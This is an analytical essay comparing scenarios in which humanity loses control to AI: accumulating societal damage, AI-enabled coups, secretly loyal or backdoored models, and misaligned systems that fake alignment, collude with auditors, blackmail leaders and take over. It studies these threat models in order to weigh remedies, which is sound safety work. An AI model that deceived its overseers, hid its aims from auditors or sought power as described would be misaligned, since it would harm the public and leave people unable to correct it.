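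Kasirzadeh compares the accumulation of risks to slowly boiling a frog, which supposedly stays in the water because it never notices the change. Real frogs generally jump out when the water gets uncomfortable, and Jedlička expects societies to react similarly, as he also argues about gradual disempowerment. He points to the Writers Guild of America, which went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. He also argues that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and may organise better than the machine-breakers of the past.

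People have repaired accumulating damage before. Scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals in spray cans and fridges could destroy the ozone layer. Researchers reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the chemicals, and the layer is now slowly recovering. But the ozone problem had one measurable cause and affordable substitutes. Climate change has neither advantage to the same degree, and emissions kept rising for decades after the warnings. The harms in MISTER look more like climate change, because they have many causes and come from products that people find useful.

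Vredenburgh gives a stronger reason why correction might come too late, using a financial crisis as her model. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the early failures did little damage and did not lead to stricter rules. Like the power stations at 89 units, the banks looked safe until they were close to the threshold. She concludes that accumulative risk may not produce an accident that frightens governments into acting before the collapse. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), which uses the term for slow harms that need not end in collapse, argues that people find it easier to imagine and discuss a single catastrophe than damage from everyday use.

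Caution is also difficult when each decision adds only a little risk. The precautionary principle says roughly that governments should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. Suppose that 1,000 separate decisions to use AI each carry an independent 0.01% chance of causing a disaster. Any one of them looks acceptable, but together they give a chance of

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

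Vredenburgh points out that the principle doesn't specify whether to judge the decisions separately or together. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a serious political problem, but they think the principle, properly applied, would still require a ban at some point. They argue that each year of AI development makes the technology harder to remove later, which should count against developing it now, and that the growing risk must eventually exceed whatever limit people have set. Their argument is right in theory, but it helps only if someone can estimate the total risk.

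Stress tests, which estimate whether banks could survive a sudden shock, offer a partial solution. Central banks have used them much more since the 2008 crisis. Vredenburgh would like similar tests of how vulnerable society is to AI, and Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share their findings. Such a test would show that the power stations were vulnerable at 89 units, since an engineer could calculate what would happen if one of them failed.

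Nobody can yet make that calculation for a society. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful by arguing that its complexity is an advantage, because it reflects the real world and shows what to monitor. Her reply would be more convincing if she could say where a threshold lies. She leaves this to later work, along with the computer simulations that might test the hypothesis. Until then, almost any series of bad news about AI could seem to confirm the hypothesis, and a decade with little bad news would not count against it.

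### Whether a collapse would be permanent

Kasirzadeh first considers the objection that people might rebuild even if the damage went uncorrected and society broke down, since civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a collapse in one region could quickly become global. As evidence she cites Covid-19, which began in one place and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

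The COVID-19 pandemic shows how fast trouble can spread, but it is a poor example of lasting damage. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its 2019 level in 2021. The international connections that spread the virus also helped people fight it. Researchers published its genetic sequence in January 2020, and several countries were using vaccines by the end of the year.

Her reply still contains a good point, because past societies that collapsed often had neighbours who could help them recover. When the palaces of Bronze Age Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost writing for roughly four centuries, and they regained it by adapting the Phoenician alphabet. A worldwide collapse would leave no such neighbours, but it seems less likely given Jedlička's account of how differently regions are adopting AI, because the European Union, China and the United States have different rules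 and institutions and might not all fail together. A single region that kept functioning could help the others recover.

A collapse would probably leave enough people to rebuild. If a catastrophe in 2040 killed 90% of humanity, about 900 million people would remain, close to the world's population in 1800. They would have libraries and plenty of scrap metal, though less coal and oil near the surface than their ancestors had. They would not have to overthrow a ruler, as people living under a dominant AI system would.

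*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a formula that shows how much depends on recovery:

existential risk through catastrophe = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*)

Here *Q* is the probability that people avoid extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment after the catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and *Q* is 99%, the existential risk is 0.1%. If *Q* is 80%, the risk is 2%, or 20 times as high. Kasirzadeh says a great deal about the chance of a catastrophe but very little about *Q*. Kasirzadeh uses MISTER to explain how the world could fall into chaos, but not why people could never get out of it.

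Crossing a threshold does not necessarily make a collapse permanent. Engineers can restart a failed power grid after reducing the demand on it. Some systems are harder to restore. A shallow lake turned murky by fertiliser may stay murky even after pollution falls to a level at which the water used to be clear, but people have cleared such lakes by removing some of the fish. They needed to know how lakes work to do this, so the loss of human skills might be the best explanation of how a collapse could last. If AI had run the power grids and chemical plants for a generation, very few survivors might have ever run one themselves. Rebuilding would then be slower and more painful, but they could still learn from books and from their mistakes, as the people who built the first grids did.

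## A small group that rules through AI

Civilisation could keep working, perhaps better than ever, while one person or a small group controlled the AI that ran it. Those few people would decide where civilisation went. Nearly everyone else would have no say and, unlike the survivors of a collapse, would have a ruler to overthrow.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group could come to rule through AI even in an established democracy. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers.

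### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that they had received orders to drag the legislators out. The troops didn't do it, and the legislators voted the decree down within hours.

Davidson and colleagues mention a case from 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals caused an outcry that helped end Nixon's presidency.

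Robots trained to obey the president would have cleared the assembly. AI officials could carry out an illegal order without anyone resigning and causing a scandal. The new ruler could even replace his own supporters with AI, whereas past dictators had to keep rewarding theirs.

People who plan a coup need accomplices, any of whom may expose the plot. If a plot needs 50 people and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only three people, that chance rises to about 86%.

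### Loyalty and access

Davidson and colleagues identify three developments that would make such a coup more likely. One is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to the leader of an institution. They don't expect this by default, since there will be pressure to make government and military AI follow the law. But a country that fears war might hurriedly deploy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without a clear rule for when the two conflict. Nobody would then know whether the robots would obey an illegal order until the head of state gave one.

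The second is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could tell the systems that do its research to make the next model loyal to him while it appears to serve its users. That model would pass the loyalty on to the successors it helped build, and the army could eventually buy robots that run on one of them. An ordinary backdoor makes a model misbehave in response to a few chosen inputs, whereas a secretly loyal system would look for ways to advance its master's interests. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but in 2025 the deception was crude and easy to discover. Better AI will also help auditors, though they may have to work with weaker systems than the company they are auditing.

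The third is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion systems that each think as well as a person. Because these systems would work around the clock, they could do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide, so the estimates range from a quarter of that workforce to 2,500 times its size. Davidson and colleagues favour the high end, but the width of the range shows that the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

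A company's leaders might keep such systems to themselves. They could restrict employees' access on security grounds while exempting themselves, and few employees would need access once AI did the research. A short lead over other companies might also be a large advantage. The paper gives a 40% chance that, in the four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three recent years, roughly the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

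In the paper's main story, a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves runs the US government's only advanced AI project in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer to him, and has them build into every later model a secret loyalty that no outside organisation can detect. When the president moves towards war, Reeves sends the army's robots to surround the White House. The story shows how the three developments reinforce one another, but it depends on the government buying all its military AI from one supplier and keeping no independent way to switch it off.

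### Routes to power

A plotter could seize power without controlling the whole army. A few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson and colleagues describe several ways to get that much force, or to succeed without it.

| Route | What the plotter needs | What would make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering military robots to seize power | Robots that put his orders above the law | Putting different officers in charge of small groups of robots |
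| Giving military AI a secret loyalty | Control over how developers train it | Buying from suppliers that use different AI |
| Hacking the army's robots | Hacking AI that defenders cannot match | Repairing weaknesses early and fitting simple off-switches |
| Building a private robot army | Automated factories that nobody inspects | Inspecting any factory that could make weapons |
| Wearing down democracy from within | AI for surveillance, propaganda and legal tactics | Giving opponents and courts equally good AI |

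The last route is the most familiar, because elected leaders have often weakened courts and the press without AI. It also needs no robots. A private robot army is less plausible, because the factories to build it would need land, materials and electricity, and other people would notice.

The paper leaves aside a slower possibility, in which a company with a monopoly on the best AI outgrows the state. If the company began with 1% of a country's output and grew by 50% a year while everything else grew by 5%, it would produce half of the total after about 13 years. It might do this without breaking any law, but governments would have most of that time to tax it or split it up, and good reason to do so.

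### Whether such a regime could last

The economist Bryan Caplan worried about permanent tyranny before modern AI existed. He wrote *The totalitarian threat* (2008) for a book on global catastrophic risks and posted extracts on Econlib (2005). In the extracts, he asks whether the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended quickly because such regimes cannot last or because the world was lucky.

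Caplan's answer combines two of the causes of collapse described earlier, succession and the example of freer countries. A totalitarian regime lasts only if its next leaders still believe in it, but it has to expose them to freer countries or fall dangerously behind. He concludes that the great technological danger is anything that solves the succession problem, and that the great political danger is movement towards world government, because a world government would leave no freer country to compare with.

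AI might remove the need for successors. Keeping a system's goals fixed is the hardest part of any lock-in, but if they stayed fixed, the system could study foreign technology for centuries without coming to favor foreign political freedoms. It could also keep enforcing the wishes of the regime's founder after he died. No living human would then be making the decisions, so humans would have lost control of their future even on the narrowest definition.

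Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand (quoted in Econlib, 2008). He admitted that this involved guesswork. Spread evenly, the estimate is about 0.5% per century. It is not an estimate of the risk from AI, and anyone who thinks AI could solve the succession problem has a reason to put the chance higher.

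He also warned that people who want a world government to manage other global risks could bring about this one. Merging all advanced AI development into one project involves a similar tradeoff. It could end a dangerous race and make theft harder, but no outsider would then understand the technology well enough to check the project for secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise against a merger unless other risks make it necessary.

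### From one country to the world

A coup in a single country would settle humanity's future only if that country dominated the rest. Otherwise, foreign states could still prevent its leaders from ruling forever, unless those states had agreed by treaty not to interfere.

Amadori and colleagues call the belief that this could happen the "dominance doctrine". It holds that the first state or company to build superintelligence and keep it under control would gain a decisive strategic advantage. That state or company could then shut down every other AI programme by force or threat and maintain a world order that nobody could challenge. Some who hold this view hope that a coalition of democracies will build superintelligence first and use its position to persuade other countries not to build such systems. But a democracy that succeeded might not stay a democracy, because whoever controlled the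 superintelligence, such as an engineer with a backdoor, could overthrow the government in a "snap coup".

The doctrine assumes that any gap between the leader and its rivals would keep growing once AI did the research. The earlier arithmetic about leads showed that this assumption fails if rivals soon buy or steal the same AI. Amadori and colleagues contrast the doctrine with a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over many jobs without letting any state overpower the others. The first doctrine is more plausible if progress is sudden. A very large lead would make both a coup at home and domination abroad easier, so the two are more likely to happen in succession than if they were unrelated.

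### Whether humanity would have lost control

Bales treats a seizure of power by a group of humans, such as rule by a dictator, as a form of disempowerment separate from what he calls disenfranchisement. There are good reasons for this distinction. A human ruler can change his mind or give power back. George Washington stepped down after two terms as president, although he could probably have won a third. Even a selfish ruler will probably want a world with people in it, which a misaligned AI system might not. The remedies differ too. If researchers learned to make AI do exactly what its owner wanted, an AI takeover would become much less likely, but the same advance would give a general planning a coup more reliable robots.

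Another argument for keeping rule by a small group separate from humanity's loss of control is that most people in history had no vote. If rule by a few counted as loss of control, humanity would have lost control thousands of years ago. This argument is weaker, because past rulers needed their subjects' work and had to worry about revolt. People ruled through AI would have neither kind of influence.

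The opposing argument is that humanity is a group, and control by one member is not control by the group. If one passenger hijacks an aeroplane, the passengers as a group are not in charge of it. Humanity would also lack control under Chin and colleagues' definition, because billions of people might agree on what they wanted and be unable to bring any of it about. Bales's main definition of disenfranchisement excludes this situation, but in a footnote he relates disenfranchisement to a loss of "power-with", the ability to act with others for shared ends. The ruler's subjects would have lost nearly all of that power, so the footnote supports counting them as disenfranchised.

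Under the definition used so far, this is not a loss of control, because humans would still decide the main course of civilisation. But humanity as a group would have lost control, and almost everyone alive would find the difference hard to notice. The size of the ruling group also matters. Rule by a hundred million people who voted among themselves would resemble the many nineteenth-century states that denied the vote to women and the poor, while rule by one man with a robot army would not. No exact group size separates the two cases.

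### How the ruler could lose control to AI

The ruler would have replaced the people who could refuse his orders, and with them the people who could tell him what was going on. Suppose a million AI officials each make one important decision a day. If he spent 16 hours a day reviewing every decision, he would have about 0.06 seconds for each, so he would have to let an AI adviser choose which ones he saw.

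An honest AI adviser might help the ruler stay in control, since he could ask it directly whether he was losing power, as Greenblatt suggested in the debate about gradual disempowerment. But he would have trouble checking its answer, because he would have silenced the opposition parties, newspapers and courts that look for a government's mistakes in a democracy. He could have AI systems from several makers check one another, but each independent system might help someone overthrow him. If he trusted a single adviser and approved whatever it recommended, he would keep his title while the AI made the decisions.

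The plotter's AI systems might also be misaligned. Davidson and colleagues accept that a coup carried out with deceptive AI could succeed only until the AI seized power for itself. In the online discussion *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that attempting a coup would make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotter has to trust AI to seize power and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. Secret loyalties add to the risk, because a company head who trains a system to hide its aims from every auditor also teaches it how to hide them from him.

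The same commenter suggests that if the AI handed power to the plotter, this would be some evidence that it was aligned. The evidence would be limited, because a misaligned system that still needed people to make its chips would have a good reason to hand over power and wait. If there was a 20% chance that the system was misaligned, and an aligned system would hand over power 95% of the time and a misaligned one 50% of the time, a handover would lower the chance that it was misaligned only to about 12%.

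### What might prevent it

Rivals with equally good AI could expose a plot or defend against it. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to leave fewer developers at the frontier, although the number may instead grow. They cite a dataset in which four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. Several companies also remained close together in 2026. Rivals are a better defence against the head of an AI company than against a president, because a president whose robots already obey him doesn't need better AI than anyone else.

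Leaks are most likely early on, while a company still employs many researchers and an army still needs many officers. Each round of automation removes people who might have noticed a plot. Whistleblower protections therefore help most before the technology is ready. Later, outside auditors would have to take over some of the employees' role.

Developers could also train models to obey the law, refuse to insert secret loyalties and warn outsiders when somebody asks for help with a coup. But companies keep versions without such restrictions for their own research, and a blanket refusal would block useful work, because researchers who study how to detect secret loyalties may have to create some. The law is also least clear in a constitutional crisis, and letting a committee settle unclear cases could give the committee too much power. If a supreme court declared that it now ran the country,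 soldiers would probably ignore it, but robots trained to defer to the court might not. The Hugging Face incident also showed that models cannot be relied on to raise the alarm by themselves.

Laws could require several suppliers, a divided chain of command and off-switches that don't depend on the AI's cooperation. A leader seeking absolute power might remove these checks, but Davidson and colleagues reply that he could not remove all of them alone, and that many leaders would never consider a coup without an obvious opportunity. American history gives this some support. No president won a third term until Franklin Roosevelt did in 1940, although no law forbade it, and the country added a two-term limit to its constitution in 1951. Similar rules for AI would be easiest to agree on while powerful people do not know which of them would win, since each then has a selfish reason to want protection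 from the others.

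## The scenarios compared

In 2021, the researchers Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin compared seven stories about losing control to AI to find which assumptions separated them: the sudden "brain in a box", Kokotajlo's slow take-off that ends with one winner, Christiano's three stories, and Critch's production web and Flash Economy. They use "takeover" for any future in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most important decisions, including futures where people hand over power gradually.

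They found that three variables were enough to tell the seven stories apart.

- Speed, meaning whether AI capability suddenly grows much faster than past progress would suggest.
- Whether one AI system takes over or many.
- The kind of misalignment, inner or outer, and how far the systems' goals are from what people want.

Brain in a box is a fast scenario with one AI system, the Flash Economy is a fast one with several, and Kokotajlo's story is a slow one with a single system. The other four are slow scenarios with many systems and differ mainly in those systems' goals.

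Clarke and Martin compare a training objective to a window through which a system sees the world. The window is large in Christiano's first story, where the systems' scores depend on so many measures of human welfare that they could hardly kill everyone without ruining those scores. Clarke and Martin guess there is about an even chance that the systems would leave some people alone. In Christiano's 2021 story, the systems can fool the sensors more easily, so people are less likely to survive. In the production web, the systems are scored on little except output, and everyone dies.

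A narrower window should also mean more accidents early on, because fewer kinds of harm reduce the systems' scores. The point of no return also comes sooner, since the systems have less need to appear well-behaved. But accidents make people cautious, so a scenario with frequent disasters is hard to believe unless competition is strong enough to explain why anyone keeps deploying the systems. The scenarios with the worst goals therefore need the strongest competition. The prediction about accidents fails, however, if the systems can foresee punishment. For example, a factory system and its auditor would not collude yet if both expected to be caught, so people would see no accident.

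Clarke and Martin also list some secondary variables: how far the systems pursue long-term plans, how general their abilities are, how strong competition is, what makes the result irreversible, how alike the systems are, and whether they cooperate or fight. The first two don't distinguish the seven stories, because the systems in all seven are very general and can plan.

### What the stories assume about people

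Fast scenarios assume a system so capable that it can take control starting with almost nothing, but they require few human mistakes beyond building it and letting it out. Slow scenarios can happen with less capable systems, but they require much more human error, because companies and governments have to keep deploying dangerous AI for years.

Whether the owners of AI systems would stop using them if they proved dangerous depends on whether the danger is more like that of nuclear weapons or that of fossil fuels. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, partly because the harm would be immediate and the attacker might share it. But people kept burning coal and oil after the first good evidence of climate change, because the profits were immediate and the damage came later, mostly to others. If AI failures quickly hurt the systems' owners, the owners would probably stop. Most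 scenarios in which humanity loses control gradually assume that the harm would instead come later and fall mostly on others, as with climate change.

Partial success at alignment could be more dangerous than obvious failure. Martin uses "hackability" to mean how far people can correct AI systems with short-term fixes. If no fix ever worked, repeated accidents might persuade people to stop building such systems, and if fixes always worked, the systems would end up safe. In the worst case, fixes work on weaker systems, so people gain confidence and hand over more decisions, and then the fixes fail on stronger systems.

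Clarke and Martin's classification is very useful for scenarios involving misaligned AI, but it doesn't cover those in which obedient AI systems leave people without influence, a collapse leaves nobody in charge, or a dictator has a robot army.

### Two other classifications

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* covers a wider range of dangers, including biological weapons and environmental damage. It describes each by seven dimensions:

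- intent (whether someone means to cause harm)
- competency (whether AI does harm by succeeding or by failing)
- entity (whether people, AI or both are responsible)
- polarity (one agent or several)
- linearity (a direct chain of causes or a web of feedback)
- reach (whether outsiders suffer)
- order (a direct effect or a knock-on effect).

The paper describes sudden loss of control as single-agent and linear, and gradual loss as multi-agent and non-linear. This ties speed to the number of systems, so neither category fits the Flash Economy or Kokotajlo's slow path to one winner. The paper also defines gradual loss much as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, but illustrates it with a story of gradual disempowerment, so one category covers two of the five types.

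Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, place five scenarios on two axes, which are how fast AI improves and how far a few developers dominate it. They acknowledge that they haven't defined the axes precisely. Each scenario has two endings. In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' web version of the study, both endings of the Take-off scenario share the same history until 2030. AI systems then help people to prosper in one ending, while in the other most of the advanced systems turn out to have been pretending to be aligned, and they take over. Since the endings don't differ on either axis until they split, the two axes cannot determine whether humans stay in control.

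Even the happier ending is hard to classify. People become healthy and rich, but AI systems make most decisions and no longer act solely in human interests. Eventually progress slows so that humanity can decide what kind of future it wants. People would still control their future if they could really choose and the systems followed their choice, but they would already have lost control if the systems only collected opinions and then did what they judged best.

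### Three kinds of speed

Writers often call a scenario fast or slow as though it had one speed. Barrett and colleagues, for example, note in their review of the literature that loss of control could be instantaneous or take years. But at least three quantities matter:

- growth in capability, or how quickly AI systems improve
- transfer of power, or how quickly decisions, money and weapons pass out of human hands
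- warning time, or how long people have between the first clear warning and the point of no return.

The stock market crash of 6 May 2010, known as the Flash Crash, shows that damage can be sudden even when control was handed over gradually. *Dimensional Characterization* recounts that US share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, at one point erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. Traders had spent years handing their decisions to algorithms, which did not suddenly become more intelligent that afternoon.

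In the bad ending of Take-off, all three speeds differ. AI companies automate more and more of their own research from 2025, and within about four years they release systems that the story calls superintelligent. Power changes hands more slowly. The head of the leading company starts asking its AI for strategic advice in 2028, and by 2030 the humans who nominally run organisations mostly approve what AI recommends. The open seizure of power takes one day in early 2032.

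The warning time is the hardest to work out. A small team at the leading company suspects in late 2027 that its models are only acting aligned, but its tests are inconclusive and executives dismiss the concern. The first clear warning is the seizure itself. If the point of no return comes in 2030, when AI runs the organisations and new factories are producing robots in large numbers, the warning time is about minus two years.

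A positive warning time may also be too short. If governments need four years to negotiate and enforce a treaty, three years' warning isn't enough, even if nothing happens suddenly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses a related idea as a gap between AI's capabilities and people's capacity to control them:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do at time *t*, and C_control(t) is how well people can understand, monitor, restrain and interrupt them. Nobody has a common unit for the two, so the formula can't be used to predict when control will fail. A widening gap may be harmless if the safeguards have enough margin, and the gap may already be too wide even if it has stopped growing.

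### The five types side by side

The table divides the five types into their main variants. Under "Speed", the first entry is how fast capability grows and the second is how fast power is transferred. The last column uses four definitions of loss of control.

- Model: people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model, as in the EU's Code of Practice.
- Systems: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, as in the 2026 Safety Report.
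- Future: humans no longer decide, by any process, the main course of civilisation.
- Group: humanity as a whole can't set goals and reliably achieve them, which applies the definition of Chin and colleagues to everyone together.

| Type and variant | Mechanism | Speed | AI systems | Does anyone seize power? | Misalignment needed? | Early warnings | Point of no return | End state | Definitions met |
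|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant AI, sudden | It improves itself and overpowers everyone | Months; days | One | Yes, the AI | Yes | Few | Its lead becomes decisive | Extinction or AI rule | All four |
| One dominant AI, with human help | People give it power that it later uses against them | Months or years; years, then days | One | Yes, the AI | Yes | Some, but leaders carry on | People can no longer remove it | Extinction or AI rule | All four |
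| Many AIs, proxy goals | Systems improve the measurements, not people's lives | Years; years | Many | Disputed | Yes | Scandals that people partly fix | Unclear | People may survive with little influence | All four, at no clear date |
| Many AIs, production web or Flash Economy | Automated firms stop needing people | Months or years; a year or much longer | Several or many | Disputed | Yes | Prosperity hides them | People depend on factories they can't close | Extinction | All four |
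| Many AIs, cascade | Influence-seeking systems fail together | Years; years, then days | Many | Yes, perhaps without a joint plan | Yes | Small failures | Society could no longer recover from a joint failure | Survivors without control, or extinction | All four |
| Gradual loss of influence | AI replaces people in the economy, culture and state | Years; years or decades | Many | No | Disputed | Slow trends | People lack the means to regain influence | Anything from comfort to extinction | Future and group; others disputed |
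| Accumulated damage | A weakened society meets a shock | Years; years, then days | Many | No | No | Many, but hard to add up | Disputed | Lasting collapse | Future and group, if permanent |
| Rule by a few, coup | AI replaces soldiers and officials | Months or years; days | One or several | Yes, people | No | Leaks and suspicious orders | Nobody at home or abroad can remove the rulers | Dictatorship | Group |
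| Rule by a few, step by step | Leaders use AI to weaken courts, press and elections | Years; years | One or several | Yes, people | No | Many, mostly political | Nobody at home or abroad can remove the rulers | Dictatorship | Group |

### Entries open to dispute

It is unclear whether anyone seizes power in the proxy-goal story or the production web. In both, people hand over factories and decisions voluntarily, and the systems may never need to attack. Martin's follow-up concludes that the systems in Christiano's first story need essentially no ability to take over by force. However, the production web does seize power once it is prepared to use force to keep factories that people originally gave it.

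Whether gradual loss of influence requires misalignment depends on whom the AI is meant to serve. If alignment means doing what the owner intends, a well-aligned system can still put its owner's employees out of work and weaken their political influence. If it means serving the long-term interests of everyone affected, any AI that helps disempower humanity is misaligned by definition. The second definition settles the question too easily, because it leaves no separate term for the technical problem of getting a system to follow instructions.

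A disaster could also begin with an ordinary fault. Stix and colleagues argue in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that solving alignment would not prevent what they call pure malfunctions, failures unrelated to a system's goals. They describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. A software error might then shut down power grids or start a war. But faulty software would not resist repair, so the result would usually resemble accumulated damage more than a takeover.

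Another scenario from Martin's follow-up is harder to classify because it is partly misalignment and partly incompetence. Several countries entrust their defence to AI systems that represent them faithfully but misjudge how rivals will behave and who would win a war. The systems enter an arms race and commit in advance to fighting, and their operators can't make them stand down when war breaks out. The systems had the right goals for most of the story, and it became clear only in the crisis that they would not take new orders.

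All four definitions count an AI takeover as a loss of control, but they disagree about almost every other scenario. People who argue over whether gradual disempowerment is a loss of control are therefore often disagreeing about what the term means. A robot-backed dictatorship clearly meets only the group definition, since the dictator is human and his machines obey him.

### How one scenario leads to another

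Growing dependence on AI makes a takeover easier. Suppose that AI systems control a share *s* of a country's money, factories and weapons, and use them *k* times as effectively as their opponents use the rest. They have the stronger side if

*k* > (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

With 1% of the resources, the systems must be more than 99 times as effective; with 10%, more than nine times; and with a third, more than twice. Once they control over half, they could win even without an advantage in skill. Real conflicts depend on much more than total resources, but the calculation shows why a sealed-off system would need extraordinary abilities while one that already ran the army might not. Gradual loss of influence is therefore dangerous even if people could live well without political power, because it leaves them with little defence if the systems are misaligned.

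Accumulated damage can have a similar effect. In a scenario that Martin calls "compounding disasters", an AI adviser leads a government into terrible policy mistakes, and autonomous weapons attack cities before anyone can destroy the weapons. Each disaster leaves society weaker, until AI systems of fairly modest ability can take over. A minor accident in a healthy society may serve as a warning and prompt better rules, but a serious one may damage the institutions that would have to write them.

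A world with many powerful AI systems can become a world with only one, either because one system pulls ahead or because the systems agree to build a common successor. Rule by a few people can also turn into rule by AI if the rulers can no longer check what their systems are doing.

### A mixed story

The bad ending of Take-off contains several of these transitions. It begins with a gradual loss of influence, as companies that adopt the best AI outcompete the rest and managers who once overruled its advice learn that it is nearly always right. Damage also accumulates as cyberattacks cause repeated outages and terrorists use a freely available model to help make a virus, which kills a few people before a strict lockdown stops it.

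Most of the world's advanced AI systems are misaligned, with different and often conflicting goals, and they have spent months negotiating to avoid destroying one another. In early 2032, small drones assassinate dozens of political and business leaders within 24 hours. The replacements all want to build robots faster, and the AI systems blackmail some of the surviving leaders into supporting this. The systems agree to build a single successor, Descendent, whose goals are a weighted compromise among theirs. Some of them cared about people, so Descendent sets aside areas of the Earth about as large as North America, where humans live comfortably but may never leave. By 2196, only 220 million humans remain.

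This story fits different rows of the table at different times. An observer would classify it as gradual loss of influence in 2030, many misaligned systems in early 2032, and one dominant AI a year later. The end state meets all four definitions.

Removing one part at a time is more informative. Without misalignment, the story might become the happier ending, in which people depend heavily on AI but may still be able to choose their future. Without years of delegation, the misaligned systems would have had far fewer robots, factories and officials to use, and might have lost. Without the virus and the outages, very little would change. The outcome therefore depends on both misalignment and delegation, and only slightly on the accumulated damage.

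This also makes the plot less plausible, because AI systems whose advice leaders already followed had little reason to expose themselves by killing those leaders. The systems might have wanted robots sooner than any human would approve, but they could have waited. A version in which they kept giving advice until nobody could refuse it would be more plausible, and the takeover would be much harder to detect.

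### Which remedies fit which types

Aligning each AI system with its owner's intentions would address the main cause of takeover by one or more AI systems. It would do much less to prevent gradual loss of influence or accumulated damage, and it could help someone planning a coup.

Limiting any one actor's lead protects against both a dominant AI and a coup, since rivals can resist a takeover. But it doesn't prevent many misaligned systems from collectively gaining power. It could also make gradual loss of influence worse, because a company with more rivals has more reason to replace slow human decisions. Someone worried about the production web might therefore want fewer competitors.

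An agreement among several developers to slow down would reduce the pressure without giving one of them a monopoly, but it would be difficult to enforce. In another scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, the United States and China pause some of their military AI programmes after a nuclear standoff, but each suspects the other of hiding data centres. Outside auditors can monitor the known sites but struggle to tell ordinary commercial use from forbidden training.

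Preserving human bargaining power means keeping people able to strike, vote, refuse orders and run essential services without AI. This is the most direct remedy for gradual loss of influence, and it makes a coup harder. It would also help people recover from a collapse, and an AI system would have to be more capable to take over. It offers little protection against a system that invents a decisive weapon within weeks. It would also require continual spending on human staff and older equipment that seem unnecessary in most years.

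Stix and colleagues recommend restricting where AI systems work, what they can reach and what they may do. These limits can contain a system whether it is misaligned or merely faulty, so developers don't have to know which. Stix and colleagues warn, however, that advanced AI might persuade people to grant it more access. The limits also wouldn't stop a leader planning a coup, because he would grant the AI more access himself.

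*Dimensional Characterization* places most precautions against sudden loss of control, such as stopping development as models approach dangerous levels of automated research, before deployment. It places most precautions against gradual loss later, because people want the capable AI that starts the process. This division is sensible, but even the later precautions need to start early, because institutions such as unions, courts and independent auditors take years to build.

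### Overlapping types and persuasive details

Although these types combine easily, they can call for different precautions. Jedlička puts the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues in one class because both assume that AI keeps progressing while people's position gradually weakens. That grouping suits his question, which is whether people would fight back, but it is less useful for choosing precautions. A backup generator might prevent a collapse, but it would not give voters any more influence over a government that no longer needed taxpayers.

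Adding up the probabilities of scenarios that overlap overstates the total. Suppose someone gives gradual loss of influence and a takeover by many systems a 6% chance each, and thinks two-thirds of the takeovers would follow a gradual loss. The chance of at least one is then 8%, not 12%.

A more serious objection is that adding details makes a story seem more likely, when it should make it seem less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, even though two events can't be more likely together than either is alone. The invasion provided a reason for the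 break, which made the break easier to imagine.

People can make the same mistake with scenarios about AI. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has about an 11% chance of happening as told. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, evidence for one step does not automatically support the next, so an impressive demonstration of hacking is weak evidence about whether people could recover from a takeover.

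But a type of scenario can be much more likely than any one story about it. If 200 mutually exclusive stories of AI takeover each had a 0.05% chance, the chance that one of them would happen would be 10%. A sceptic can also make almost anything look impossible by dividing it into enough steps and treating them as unrelated. If each of the ten steps made the next 95% likely, the whole story would have about a 60% chance. In judging Take-off, it therefore makes sense to ignore details such as the small drones and the date, and ask how likely misaligned systems are to be running most organisations before anyone has clear evidence against them.

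## How likely the scenarios are

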